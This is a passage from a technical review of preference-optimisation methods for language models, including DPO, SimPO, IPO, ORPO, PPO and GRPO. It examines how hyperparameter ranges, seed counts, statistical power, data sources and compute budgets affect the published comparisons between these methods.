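| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8% | 27.3% | 32.1% | 5.3 |
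| Llama-3-Base | 18.2% | 17.6% | 22.0% | 3.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3% | 41.1% | 44.7% | 4.4 |

SimPO also beat DPO on Arena-Hard in every setup, by between 1.2 and 7.5 points.

Meng and colleagues warned that earlier papers may have tuned their baselines too little, and they tuned every method themselves. They tried four learning rates for each method. They also tried β values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for DPO, and two values of β and six of γ for SimPO. If they ran every combination, they tested 12 settings for DPO and 48 for SimPO.

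The extra settings probably explain little of SimPO's lead. If all the settings were equally good and each score had random noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, a typical figure for this benchmark, the best of 48 would beat the best of 12 by about half a point. R-DPO's ranges also allow 48 combinations, and SimPO still beat it by 3.6 to 4.8 points.

The ranges are a bigger concern than the number of settings. SimPO's two values of β, 2.0 and 2.5, are close together, presumably because its developers already knew where it worked well. DPO's three values span a factor of ten, from 0.01 to 0.1, but later work found better values below 0.01.

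### Eight losses in one pipeline

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses and searched wider ranges, with at least six values of β and four learning rates planned for each loss. They fine-tuned each base model on UltraChat before training it on UltraFeedback preferences. In this search, DPO did best at β = 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B and at β = 0.005 on Mistral 7B.

IPO, whose loss sets a finite target for each pair, shows how much the range of coefficients searched can matter. In the Mistral-Base setup, Meng and colleagues measured a length-controlled win rate of 11.8% for IPO and 21.5% for SimPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues, using the same base model and datasets, report 24.5% for IPO and 23.1% for SimPO. Their best IPO coefficient was 0.001, whereas the lowest that Meng and colleagues tried was 0.01. Under the published formula, these values correspond to target gaps of 500 and 50 nats.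 The two pipelines also differed in learning-rate schedule and sampling temperature, so the coefficient may not account for the whole change. But SimPO's win rate rose only 1.6 points with the same change of pipeline.

SimPO's lead over DPO on Arena-Hard also shrank, from 7.5 points in Meng and colleagues' Llama-3-Base setup to 2.5 points in the closest setup of Gorbatovski and colleagues, where each score has a confidence interval of about ±1.9.

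ORPO and ASFT originally had no β to tune. *RainbowPO* shows that when the two responses have similar average log-probabilities, ORPO's odds term behaves like a length-normalised loss with a built-in β of $1/(1-p_l)$, where $p_l$ is the average token probability of the losing response. This value is always above 1. When Gorbatovski and colleagues added a tunable β, its best value was between 0.2 and 0.7 in all four of their chat and summarisation setups, so the original loss was too steep for all of them.

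Tuning β raised the win rate on Reddit summaries by 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 points for ASFT. With tuning, ASFT reached 87.2%, against 91.2% for DPO. Subtracting the gain gives ASFT a win rate of about 44% with β left at 1, so a paper that compared untuned ASFT with DPO would have reported a gap of 47 points instead of 4.

Converting ORPO from one stage to two also helped. In a test that used only UltraFeedback, its length-controlled win rate rose from 14.8% to 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%. The two-stage figure is the better guide to the odds ratio itself, although the one-stage figure better represents ORPO as published.

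### When the best value is at the edge of the range

If a method does best at the largest or smallest value tried, a better value may lie outside the range. The next table gives the Arena-Hard scores that Gorbatovski and colleagues report for Llama 3.1 8B, with the number of settings their ranges imply. Pairwise losses compare the two responses, while pointwise losses score each response separately.

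| Loss | Type | Settings | Best learning rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | Pairwise | 7 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ (only one tried) | 21.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 24 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 20.9% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 18 | 10⁻⁶ (highest tried) | 19.1% |
| DPO | Pairwise | 18 | 10⁻⁶ (highest tried) | 19.0% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 28 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ (lowest tried) | 17.3% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 24 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ (lowest tried) | 15.2% |
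| NCA | Pointwise | 36 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ (lowest tried) | 15.1% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 24 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 13.5% |

SimPO scored highest, and it was tuned over the fewest settings. Five of the eight losses did best at an edge of the learning-rate range, so DPO and IPO might have scored higher with a larger learning rate, and three of the pointwise losses with a smaller one. We can't tell which group would have gained more from a wider search.

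This problem occurred in the summarisation task. The planned range for ASFT went down to β = 0.05. Gorbatovski and colleagues then added five smaller values to extend its curve of quality against KL divergence, and one of them, 0.001, was the best. The best value for Cal-DPO was also one they added later.

### Pairwise against pointwise

On Llama 3.1 8B, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss on Arena-Hard. The pairwise losses averaged 20.1%, and the pointwise losses averaged 15.3%. Whether a loss used a reference policy mattered less. The three losses without a reference policy (SimPO, ORPO and ASFT) averaged 18.6%, and the other five averaged 17.1%.

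The two-stage versions of ORPO and ASFT are a clean pair for seeing the difference, because both use the same log-odds $o$ of a response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta o_w-\beta o_l\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}}=-\log\sigma(\beta o_w)-\log\sigma(-\beta o_l)$$

With β = 1 and log-odds of 3 for the winning response and 1 for the losing one, ORPO's loss is 0.13 and ASFT's is 1.36. Lowering both log-odds by 2 leaves ORPO's loss unchanged, because the gap is the same, but cuts ASFT's to 0.63. Shifting all the scores for a prompt together can therefore reduce a pointwise loss even when the order is already right. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that this uses up model capacity that harder pairs need. On their account, pairwise and pointwise losses should differ most on tasks of intermediate difficulty, since a model has capacity to spare on easy tasks, and on difficult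 tasks it can't solve the hard pairs with either loss.

They tested the grouping with a permutation test. There are 70 ways to assign eight losses to two labelled groups of four, and the test counts how many give a difference at least as large as the real one. On every metric they tested for this model, only the real assignment did, so p = 1/70, or 0.014, which is the smallest value the test can produce. It would have been the same whether the groups were a tenth of a point or 50 points apart.

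The p-value also depends on the groups having been chosen before the scores were seen, because splitting any eight different scores into the top four and the bottom four gives 1/70. The Mistral 7B results are better evidence, because the same grouping again separated the losses completely on all three chat metrics. Pairwise losses also did better in maths on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, although there was no clear difference at 7 billion.

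On the easier summarisation task, seven of the eight losses had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6%. With 500 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the order of these seven losses means very little.

### Combining a reference policy with a margin

DPO and SimPO can also be two ends of a single scale. *RainbowPO* uses a loss with a mixing weight α. Let $a_\theta(y)$ and $a_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the average log-probability per token under the trained and reference policies. The loss on a pair is

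$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[a_\theta(y_w)-a_\theta(y_l)\big]-\alpha\beta\big[a_{\text{ref}}(y_w)-a_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big]-(1-\alpha)\gamma\Big)$$

This is SimPO when α = 0 and length-normalised DPO when α = 1. Values in between use part of the reference policy's log-probability gap and part of SimPO's constant margin.

In the RainbowPO paper, Zhao and colleagues tuned γ at α = 0 and then varied α with that γ. An intermediate value of α did better than either extreme. In a separate test, they added a margin to ordinary DPO at its best β, and the score fell steadily as the margin grew. A margin therefore seems to help mainly when it replaces something the reference policy would have supplied. The better result at an intermediate α suggests that the reference policy also provides some information about individual pairs that a constant margin can't.

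That second conclusion needs a check on fresh data. A mixture that includes SimPO and length-normalised DPO as special cases can't do worse than either on the score used to choose α. Even if α had no real effect, the best of several intermediate values would probably look slightly better than both special cases by chance.

### Choosing settings on the test benchmark

The same problem affects any paper that picks settings by benchmark score and then reports that score. Gorbatovski and colleagues picked the learning rate for each β by AlpacaEval 2 win rate. Meng and colleagues say they report each method's best performance after tuning. They also chose the sampling temperature for Llama-3-Base by trying five values with DPO, then used the best one for every method, which if anything favours DPO.

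Splitting AlpacaEval 2 into one half for choosing settings and another for reporting results would make the scores on both halves noisy. Researchers can instead tune on held-out prompts from the preference dataset, scored by a reward model, and run AlpacaEval 2 once at the end. A second benchmark is a partial substitute. Its questions are new, but if GPT-4 judges both benchmarks, a setting that produces responses that appeal to GPT-4's biases will score well on both.

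Picking the best score also hides how hard it was to find. One remedy is to report the best score a reader could expect from trying $k$ settings. If a sweep has $N$ scores, sorted from lowest to highest as $s_1,\dots,s_N$, the expected best of $k$ settings drawn at random without repeats is

$$B(k)=\sum_{i=k}^{N}\frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}}\,s_i$$

Suppose method A scores 20, 20, 20 and 26 at its four settings, and method B scores 23, 23, 24 and 24.

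| Settings tried | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.5 | 23.5 |
| 2 | 23.0 | 23.8 |
| 3 | 24.5 | 24.0 |
| 4 | 26.0 | 24.0 |

A normal results table would show only the last row. B is the better choice for a team that can do only one or two runs. The calculation also allows a comparison at equal budgets, without new training, when one sweep had 12 settings and the other 48. The result depends on the ranges searched, since adding values that perform badly to a sweep lowers the curve.

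A fair comparison requires running both methods, because scores for the same model can differ between papers. Meng and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 26.0% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct before any preference training, while *RainbowPO* reports 22.9%. The 3.1-point difference can't come from a preference loss, and it is nearly as large as SimPO's smallest lead over DPO.

### A comparison at shared settings

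In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared methods at fixed settings across model sizes. Li built a framework called OXRL, in which 51 algorithms share the same code for loading models, handling data and testing, and did about 240 training runs. They used Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and preference pairs generated from GSM8K maths problems.

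The main claim is that rankings reverse with size. The table gives GSM8K accuracy under two rules for reading answers. The strict rule requires the prescribed format, and the flexible rule also accepts other formats. KTO is a loss for training on responses individually labelled good or bad.

| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
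| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

SimPO goes from worst of these methods to best under the strict rule. Under the flexible rule, it is fourth of five at 7 billion parameters, and DPO is best. Li acknowledges that formatting contributes to the reversal, but the last column suggests that formatting accounts entirely for SimPO's first place.

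SimPO's strict lead over DPO at 7 billion parameters is also small, at 2.0 points on 1,319 problems. If the two models' errors were independent, this difference would have a standard error of 1.4 points before allowing for variation between training runs. Li used low-rank adaptation at this size and full fine-tuning in the main comparison at smaller sizes. The two ways of training gave similar results in a check at 3 billion parameters, but full fine-tuning at 7 billion was too expensive to test.

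SimPO's hyperparameters may explain its poor result at 1.5 billion parameters more simply than model size does. Li says that the DPO variants ran at their published defaults, but SimPO ran with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. With these settings, a pair's weight falls to one half when the chosen response's log-probability per token exceeds the rejected response's by γ/β, or 5 nats. That is roughly 7 to 25 times the gap that Meng and colleagues recommend.

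At these settings, the SimPO loss barely reduces a pair's weight as the model learns to prefer the winning response. When that response's lead in average log-probability grows from 0 to 1 nat per token, the weight falls only from 0.62 to 0.60, whereas with β = 2 and γ = 1 it would fall from 0.73 to 0.27. Li's version therefore keeps widening gaps that are already large, for both easy and hard pairs.

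In maths experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the best β was 0.1 for DPO and 20 for SimPO. They started from the base model and used a different maths dataset, so these values may not carry over exactly. Still, without tuning, Li may have given DPO close to its ideal coefficient and SimPO one that was 200 times too small.

The online method in OXRL, a version of GRPO, scored 58.0% at 1.5 billion parameters, 8.9 points above DPO. It ran with a KL coefficient of zero, while DPO ran with β = 0.1. Without the KL divergences of the two models, a reader can't tell how much of the gain came from weaker KL regularisation and how much from training on fresh samples.

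### How large a difference could five seeds detect?

Li also trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with DPO and 19 alternatives, using five random seeds for each method, and found that no alternative was significantly better than DPO. A random seed sets things such as the order of the training data, so repeating a run with new seeds shows how much the score varies by chance.

Testing 19 alternatives to DPO requires a stricter significance threshold than testing one. If all 19 were exactly as good as DPO and the tests were independent, a 5% threshold would give at least one false positive 62% of the time. Li used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/19 = 0.0026.

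ORPO averaged 53.9% and DPO 49.8%, a lead of 4.1 points (p = 0.013). This lead is not significant at the corrected threshold, although it would have been if Li had planned only that one comparison. To interpret this result, we need to know how large a lead the experiment could have detected.

If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation $s$, the difference between two averages of $n$ runs each has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. DPO's reported standard deviation was 2.27 points, which gives a standard error of 1.44 points with five runs per method. To be significant at the corrected threshold, an observed difference has to be at least about 4.3 standard errors, or 6.2 points. Even if the true lead were 6.2 points, the observed difference would be that large only about half the time. The table gives the true lead needed for an 80% chance of a significant result, assuming that both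 methods vary as much as DPO.

| Seeds per method | One planned comparison | 19 comparisons, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.6 points | 7.7 points |
| 10 | 3.0 points | 4.5 points |
| 20 | 2.1 points | 2.9 points |

The experiment would therefore probably have missed a real lead of 4 points. Li claims 80% power to detect a lead of 1 point, but with this spread the chance of detecting one is under 1%. Raising it to 80% would take about 150 seeds per method. The finding that "none of the alternatives was significantly better" is correct, but it doesn't imply the paper's further conclusion that the choice of loss is worth only about 1 point.

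A bug makes it unclear how much the runs varied. The training seed never reached the code that orders the data, so many runs with different seeds were identical. In one appendix, Li reports that DPO scored exactly 51.18% with each of three seeds, yet the table of variants gives DPO a standard deviation of 2.27 points at the same model size.

After fixing the bug, Li retrained five of the methods with three seeds each. DPO scored 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.75. (The paper gives 0.61 because it divides by 3 instead of 2.) If 0.75 were the true value for the two methods being compared, five seeds would be enough to detect a lead of about 2.6 points. But three runs give only a very rough estimate of the standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 4.7.

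SimPO's deficit of 11.5 points passed the corrected threshold and was also large in the retrained runs, so chance is a poor explanation. But a significance test doesn't show whether SimPO had suitable settings, and running another hundred seeds at γ/β = 5 would only give a more precise estimate for the same badly tuned method.

Noise can also create apparent reversals between tasks. On MATH, a harder set of 5,000 problems, SimPO rose from last place to second among five methods, and the online method fell from first to fourth. All five scored between 26.5% and 27.0%, with standard errors of about 0.6 points. Li is right that the methods barely differ on this test, but that also means we can't learn anything from the new ranking.

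### Spending the runs well

DPO is part of all 19 comparisons in Li's experiment, so one unlucky set of five DPO runs would make every alternative look better. Adding 15 DPO runs, a 15% increase in the total, would lower the standard error of every comparison from 1.44 to 1.14 points. Testing fewer alternatives would also help, because the significance threshold would be less strict.

Li cites a larger study, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher and colleagues, 2025), which compared 17 algorithms in 3,500 runs at a single model scale. That is about 200 runs per algorithm, but they were spread over different tasks, rewards and settings, so any one comparison rests on far fewer runs.

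Compute limits what most groups can run. Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments took about 651 GPU-days on A100s, and each run took 3 to 6 hours on eight GPUs. Using five seeds for every setting would have taken about nine GPU-years. Li's whole study took only about 235 GPU-hours on the faster H100, mostly because the models were small and the runs were short.

Researchers can use less compute by sweeping each method once over wide ranges, and widening them further if the best value is at an edge. They then repeat only each method's chosen setting with new seeds, and report the average of the new runs on prompts they did not use to choose the settings. For two methods and ten seeds, this adds 20 runs to the sweep. If the scores vary as much as Li's DPO runs did, this plan can detect a true difference of about 3 points, which is smaller than any of SimPO's four original leads over DPO.

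## Separating the loss from the data, the reward model and the compute

Even with equal tuning, a comparison of SimPO with PPO can't show what SimPO's loss contributes, because the two methods differ in at least five ways.

| | SimPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Fit recorded preferences, using average log-probabilities and a margin | Maximise a learned reward |
| Reference policy | None | KL penalty |
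| Source of responses | Fixed dataset | The policy in training |
| Labels | Recorded preferences only | A reward model scores each new response |
| Compute | Updates on stored text | Generation, plus reward, value and reference models |

Training is offline if the responses come from a fixed dataset and online if the current policy generates them. If PPO beats SimPO, the cause could be the fresh responses, the reward model's labels, the KL penalty, the extra compute or a combination of these.

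### A design with four cells

A factorial design tries every combination of the factors. With two of them, offline or online data and a reference policy or none, there are four cells. Suppose they had these win rates, which are invented:

| | With a reference policy | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | 50% | 53% |
| Online | 58% | 54% |

In a hypothetical comparison, PPO (online, with a reference policy) leads SimPO (offline, without one) by 5 points. This lead doesn't match the effect of changing either factor alone. Fresh responses add 8 points with a reference policy but only 1 without, while dropping the reference policy gains 3 points offline and loses 4 online. A real interaction of this kind is plausible, since Çağatan and Akgün found that online training with an entropy bonus was unstable, although SimPO trains well offline.

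Published work has filled all four cells, but mostly in separate studies:

| | With a reference policy | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | DPO, IPO | SimPO, ORPO |
| Online | PPO and GRPO with a KL penalty, online IPO, iterative DPO | PPO and GRPO with β = 0, reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, online SimPO |

Li's comparison of DPO with a penalty-free GRPO changes both factors in this table at once. *When and What to Teach* (2026), which studies agents that operate websites, sets up both DPO and SimPO within the online row. However, it resets DPO's reference policy to the latest checkpoint before every update. This restrains each update but not the total distance from the starting model, so the two versions differ less than standard DPO and SimPO do.

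A cleaner experiment could compare SimPO with length-normalised DPO. Their losses differ only in one term, which is a constant margin in SimPO and the reference policy's log-probability gap in length-normalised DPO. Researchers could train both on stored pairs and on fresh pairs, using the same reward model to label all of them. Adding a run on the original human labels would show how much the reward model matters by itself.

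The source of the responses can change which policy is optimal. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* characterises DPO's optimum for any preferences and any way of sampling pairs. If the preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, the optimum can depend on how often each response appears in the data. Suppose response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time, and the reference policy gives all three equal probability. If all pairs are equally common, DPO's optimum leaves the probabilities equal. If A and B each make up 45% of the sampled responses and C makes up 10%, the optimum at β = 1 is 49% for A, 20% for B and 31% for C. The preferences are the same in both cases, and more data wouldn't remove the difference.

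### PPO and DPO in chat and code

Xu, Fu and colleagues compared DPO with PPO in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), at a time when DPO led many academic benchmarks. On the Anthropic HH dialogue data with Llama 2 7B, a reward model not used in training scored the SFT model 0.532, DPO 0.611 and PPO 0.718.

They also tried iterative DPO, in which the current model writes new responses, a learned reward model labels them, and the latest model becomes the next reference policy. It scored 0.678, closing 63% of the gap between DPO and PPO while keeping DPO's loss. So most of PPO's lead on this score need not come from its loss. GPT-4 preferred PPO to ordinary DPO on 42 of 100 prompts and DPO on 30, with 28 ties. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

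The sweep of β helps separate the effect of the KL penalty from the other factors. The code scores are the share of problems on the APPS benchmark that a 13-billion-parameter model solved within five attempts, averaged over difficulty levels.

| | β = 0 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, dialogue reward | 0.705 | 0.720 | 0.718 | 0.629 |
| DPO, dialogue reward | – | 0.609 | 0.611 | 0.597 |
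| PPO, code | 13.0% | 14.1% | 15.1% | 14.9% |
| DPO, code | – | 12.6% | 12.0% | 12.3% |

PPO without a penalty still beat DPO at every β, so the penalty can't be the main source of its lead. But the penalty does affect the size of the lead. Raising PPO's coefficient from 0.1 to 0.2 cut it on dialogue from 0.107 to 0.032. Xu and colleagues don't report the models' KL divergences, and we can't use β to judge how strongly PPO held the model to its starting point, because the reference policy is a moving average of the policy being trained.

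On code, test cases supply the reward, so a learned reward model can't explain differences between the methods. On CodeContest, a harder benchmark, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of the test problems after SFT, 22.4% after PPO, 3.2% after iterative DPO and none after ordinary DPO. Ordinary DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset. Iterative DPO used programs the model generated itself, which helped, but it still did far worse than the SFT model it started from.

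Unequal tuning may explain part of this. For DPO, Xu and colleagues fixed β at 0.1 and the learning rate at 10⁻⁶ and searched only over batch sizes. They improved PPO in several steps, which raised the 34-billion-parameter model's score on the introductory APPS problems from 18.0% with basic PPO to 44.4% with the final version. Iterative DPO scored 34.2%, which is better than basic PPO but worse than the final version. PPO also trained for 16 epochs on code, while DPO trained for only one because its performance was already getting worse.

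On SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness, PPO's advantage over DPO depends on which pairs are kept for training. In the main results, the two methods used different data. PPO scored 99.5% on safety and 1.69 on helpfulness, against 95.8% and −2.86 for DPO. But this DPO model had trained only on pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, so the preference labels it learned from gave no information about helpfulness. When PPO used the same filtered data, it fell to 94.9% and −8.04, below DPO on both measures, and often refused to answer. On the unfiltered data, with both methods starting from a model fine-tuned on safe responses, PPO scored 99.6% and 4.47, against 71.8% and −1.62 for DPO.

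### The same labels and a smaller gap

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, controlled the labelled data more carefully. They started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter fine-tune of Llama 2, and used five preference datasets. For each dataset, they trained one model with DPO on the preference pairs and another with PPO, using a reward model trained on the same pairs. During training, the PPO model generated responses to the same prompts. They tested the models on 11 benchmarks.

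| Dataset | DPO average | PPO average | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic HH | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points, and the difference was significant at the 5% level in a paired test. The choice of dataset mattered much more, since DPO's average varied by 6.3 points across the five. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding and 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. It also scored 2.3 points higher on safety, but only because of Chatbot Arena, where it scored 79.4 against DPO's 67.3. Its average safety score on the other four datasets was slightly lower than DPO's.

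PPO's average lead is close to the size of ordinary variation between runs. In an appendix, a repeat of the UltraFeedback setup for PPO averages 61.7 instead of 62.2. This half-point difference is equal to most of that lead.

Ivison and colleagues also varied the reward model. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised PPO's overall average by only 0.6 points, but raised its maths score on GSM8K from 53% to 58%. DPO has no separate reward model to enlarge. PPO can also use unlabelled prompts, and with the larger reward model and prompts from the GSM8K training set, it scored 62% on GSM8K. A comparison that allows such additions measures what PPO can do with extra resources, so the paper's main table is better evidence of how the methods compare when they use the same labels.

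Neither part of the study compares the methods at equal distance from the reference model. Ivison and colleagues tuned both methods, choosing β = 0.01 for DPO and 0.05 for PPO with the smaller reward model, but they report no KL divergences. As they lowered PPO's β, its AlpacaEval 2 win rate kept improving but its maths score fell.

### The same loss, online and offline

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used the same loss, IPO, for both online and offline training. IPO works on any labelled pair, regardless of where the responses came from. An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled four public datasets in place of human annotators, and the offline runs trained on those pairs. For the online runs, a 770-million-parameter proxy preference model was trained on the same labels and then used to judge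 pairs of fresh responses from the policy. All runs started from the same SFT checkpoint.

Tang and colleagues plotted each checkpoint's win rate against its KL divergence from that starting point. At equal KL, the online runs generally did better, and their peak win rates were higher on all four datasets. The gap was wider on summarisation and helpfulness than on Chatbot Arena and harmlessness. Tang and colleagues call the gap statistically significant, but they show its size only in plots. The tuning favoured the offline side, because they pooled offline runs over several learning rates, coefficients and training lengths but used one configuration online. They deliberately did not match compute, and the online runs used more.

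They then tested five explanations:

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data cover more responses | Save the online run's pairs, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The stored responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the final online policy | Win rate only slightly above the SFT model's |
| Offline policies rank pairs less accurately than a preference model | Compare ranking accuracy with win rate | Little correlation |
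| The loss contrasts two responses | Fine-tune on the winner of each pair instead | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The policy is too small | Use policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

The shuffling test is the most informative. Training offline on the saved pairs in their original order repeats the online run, because the model sees the same pairs at the same points in training. Shuffling keeps every response and every label, so a reward model's labels on new responses can't explain the gap by themselves. But it makes the policy train on many responses that it would no longer write, or would not write yet. A little shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the data need to be recent but not fully up to date.

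Tang and colleagues say the test with high-quality responses shows that existing theory fails, because the theory predicts an improvement over the model that wrote the data. That seems too strong, since their formula for IPO's optimum reweights the SFT policy and so predicts an improvement over that policy. If nearly all of the SFT policy's responses lose to the stored ones, there is little basis in the formula for favouring some over others, and one would expect a small improvement.

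Tang and colleagues in effect tested online and offline training both with and without a reference policy, because IPO uses one and fine-tuning on the winner of each pair doesn't. When they fine-tuned on winners, training offline on shuffled online data matched the online runs, but with IPO it didn't. The effect of fresh sampling therefore depends on the loss. We can't attribute this difference to the reference policy, because IPO also uses the losing response, which fine-tuning on winners ignores.

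### When fresh responses should help

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) try to explain why some studies find online training essential while others find offline or purely supervised methods sufficient. They treat sampling from the current policy and lowering the probability of bad responses as separate factors. Both lead to mode-seeking objectives, under which a policy can concentrate on some good responses without imitating everything in the data. According to Ivison and colleagues, these factors matter when the best responses are far from what the starting model usually writes and the preference data are skewed. Tang and colleagues note that, in the same work, online training has no clear advantage when the reward peaks within the range of the stored data. Studies on different tasks can therefore reach different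 conclusions and all be correct.

*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) analyses the difference between offline and online training in terms of coverage, which χPO's guarantee also relies on. Online training applies the reward model and the KL penalty to responses missing from the preference pairs, which offline training leaves unchecked.

In a small example of the problem, Xu and colleagues trained simple networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each, using preferences that covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised one uncovered response from 11% to 23%. The reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

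The reward model's labels and the KL penalty are separate protections here. One could test the penalty without new labels by training DPO on its usual pairs and adding a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled responses. If this closed most of the gap, the penalty would matter more than the new labels.

### How close GRPO is to DPO

Recent work suggests that the two families differ partly in how they are described. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), *It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO* found that GRPO with two responses per prompt matched GRPO with sixteen. If one of the two responses is right and the other wrong, GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which turns rewards of 1 and 0 into +1 and −1. The update then raises the probability of the right response and lowers that of the wrong one, as DPO's does for the preferred and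 rejected responses.

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves a more general version for right-or-wrong rewards and updates without clipping. With $m$ correct and $n$ wrong responses in a group of $K$, GRPO's gradient is

$$g=\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\left(\bar s^{+}-\bar s^{-}\right)$$

where $\bar s^{+}$ and $\bar s^{-}$ are the average gradients of the log-probabilities of the correct and wrong responses. DPO's gradient is also a weighted sum of such differences. The paper calls the methods equivalent up to positive weighting.

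The weights can still lead to different policies. If people prefer a response 75% of the time, it loses in a quarter of DPO's labels, and DPO's weights balance once the log-ratio gap matches those odds. GRPO without a KL penalty keeps pushing towards the response with the higher average reward. The theorem also doesn't account for where the responses came from, which is the difference that mattered in Tang and colleagues' experiment. GRPO with two responses is best understood as an online pairwise method, and its success is little evidence about offline DPO.

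Using two responses reduces generation time, but it speeds up training less than the *Guide* claims. The *Guide* says that generation takes 60% of training time and that cutting it by a factor of eight makes training about four times as fast. On those figures, training would take 0.4 + 0.6/8 = 0.475 of the original time, which is a speed-up of 2.1. Eliminating generation entirely would give a speed-up of only 2.5.

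Small groups are also more likely to lack a contrast between right and wrong responses. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the share of groups in which all responses are right or all are wrong as $p^G+(1-p)^G$, for a success rate $p$ and group size $G$. At a success rate of 5%, that is 90% of pairs and 44% of groups of sixteen. But larger groups need more responses per prompt. Sixteen responses split into pairs across eight prompts give 0.76 groups with a contrast on average, compared with 0.56 for sixteen responses to one prompt.

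The best group size for GRPO depends on the budget. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested groups of 4 to 32 on 7-billion-parameter models. Groups of 32 gave the most improvement for a given number of prompts, but small groups were better at low compute budgets. Changing the group size may also require a new KL coefficient. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) suggests that a stronger KL penalty can offset the noise of small groups, at the risk of constraining the policy too much. A study that fixes both settings may therefore put GRPO at a disadvantage at some budgets but not others.

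### What equal compute means

Ivison and colleagues report that training on UltraFeedback took 9 hours with DPO and three days with PPO, plus another 10 hours for PPO's reward model. Generating responses took up more than 95% of PPO's training time. If the hardware was the same, PPO and its reward model together needed about nine times as long as DPO.

Counting arithmetic operations gives a very different answer. This estimate uses one forward pass over a response as the unit, counts a training pass as three units, and assumes that all responses have the same length. DPO trained for three epochs on 60,908 pairs and also ran the reference model on each response, which comes to about 1.5 million units. PPO generated one response to each of 60,908 prompts and used about 9 units per response for generation, scoring, the reference model and updates to the policy and value networks. Adding one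 epoch of reward-model training brings its total to about 0.9 million. By this rough count, PPO did less arithmetic than DPO, but it took longer because generating text one token at a time leaves most of a chip's capacity idle. Two methods that use the same number of operations can therefore differ greatly in hours or money.

PPO's lead may also shrink when its training time is reduced. When Ivison and colleagues generated responses in larger batches, PPO's training time fell from 60 hours to 12 and its average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, compared with 61.0 for DPO. Alternatively, a team could spend PPO's original 60 hours on nine DPO runs and keep the best, which would give DPO a better chance of finding good settings. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) identifies generation as a bottleneck for online DPO too, along with the cost of labelling the new responses,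 so accounting for training time affects any online method.

Best-of-n, which comes close to the reward–KL frontier, moves computation from training to use. With the 13-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-16 beat PPO on GSM8K (60.5% to 53.0%) but did worse on AlpacaEval 2 (20.5% to 26.1%). Both methods need the reward model, so the compute used to train it doesn't affect the comparison. PPO's training took about as long as generating 64,000 responses. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra responses for every answer, so after roughly 4,300 answers the extra generation has taken longer than PPO's whole training run. Including the time to score the responses would lower that number. Best-of-16 therefore uses less compute than PPO for a one-off evaluation but far more for a public chat service.

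The right budget depends on the question. Equal numbers of labelled pairs suit a comparison of how well methods use scarce human judgements. Equal accelerator time suits a team with a fixed cluster. If the models will go into service, the fair total is the training compute plus the compute per answer times the expected number of answers. Where the conclusion changes with the budget, a plot of score against compute is more useful than a comparison at one matched budget.

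### Choosing a whole pipeline

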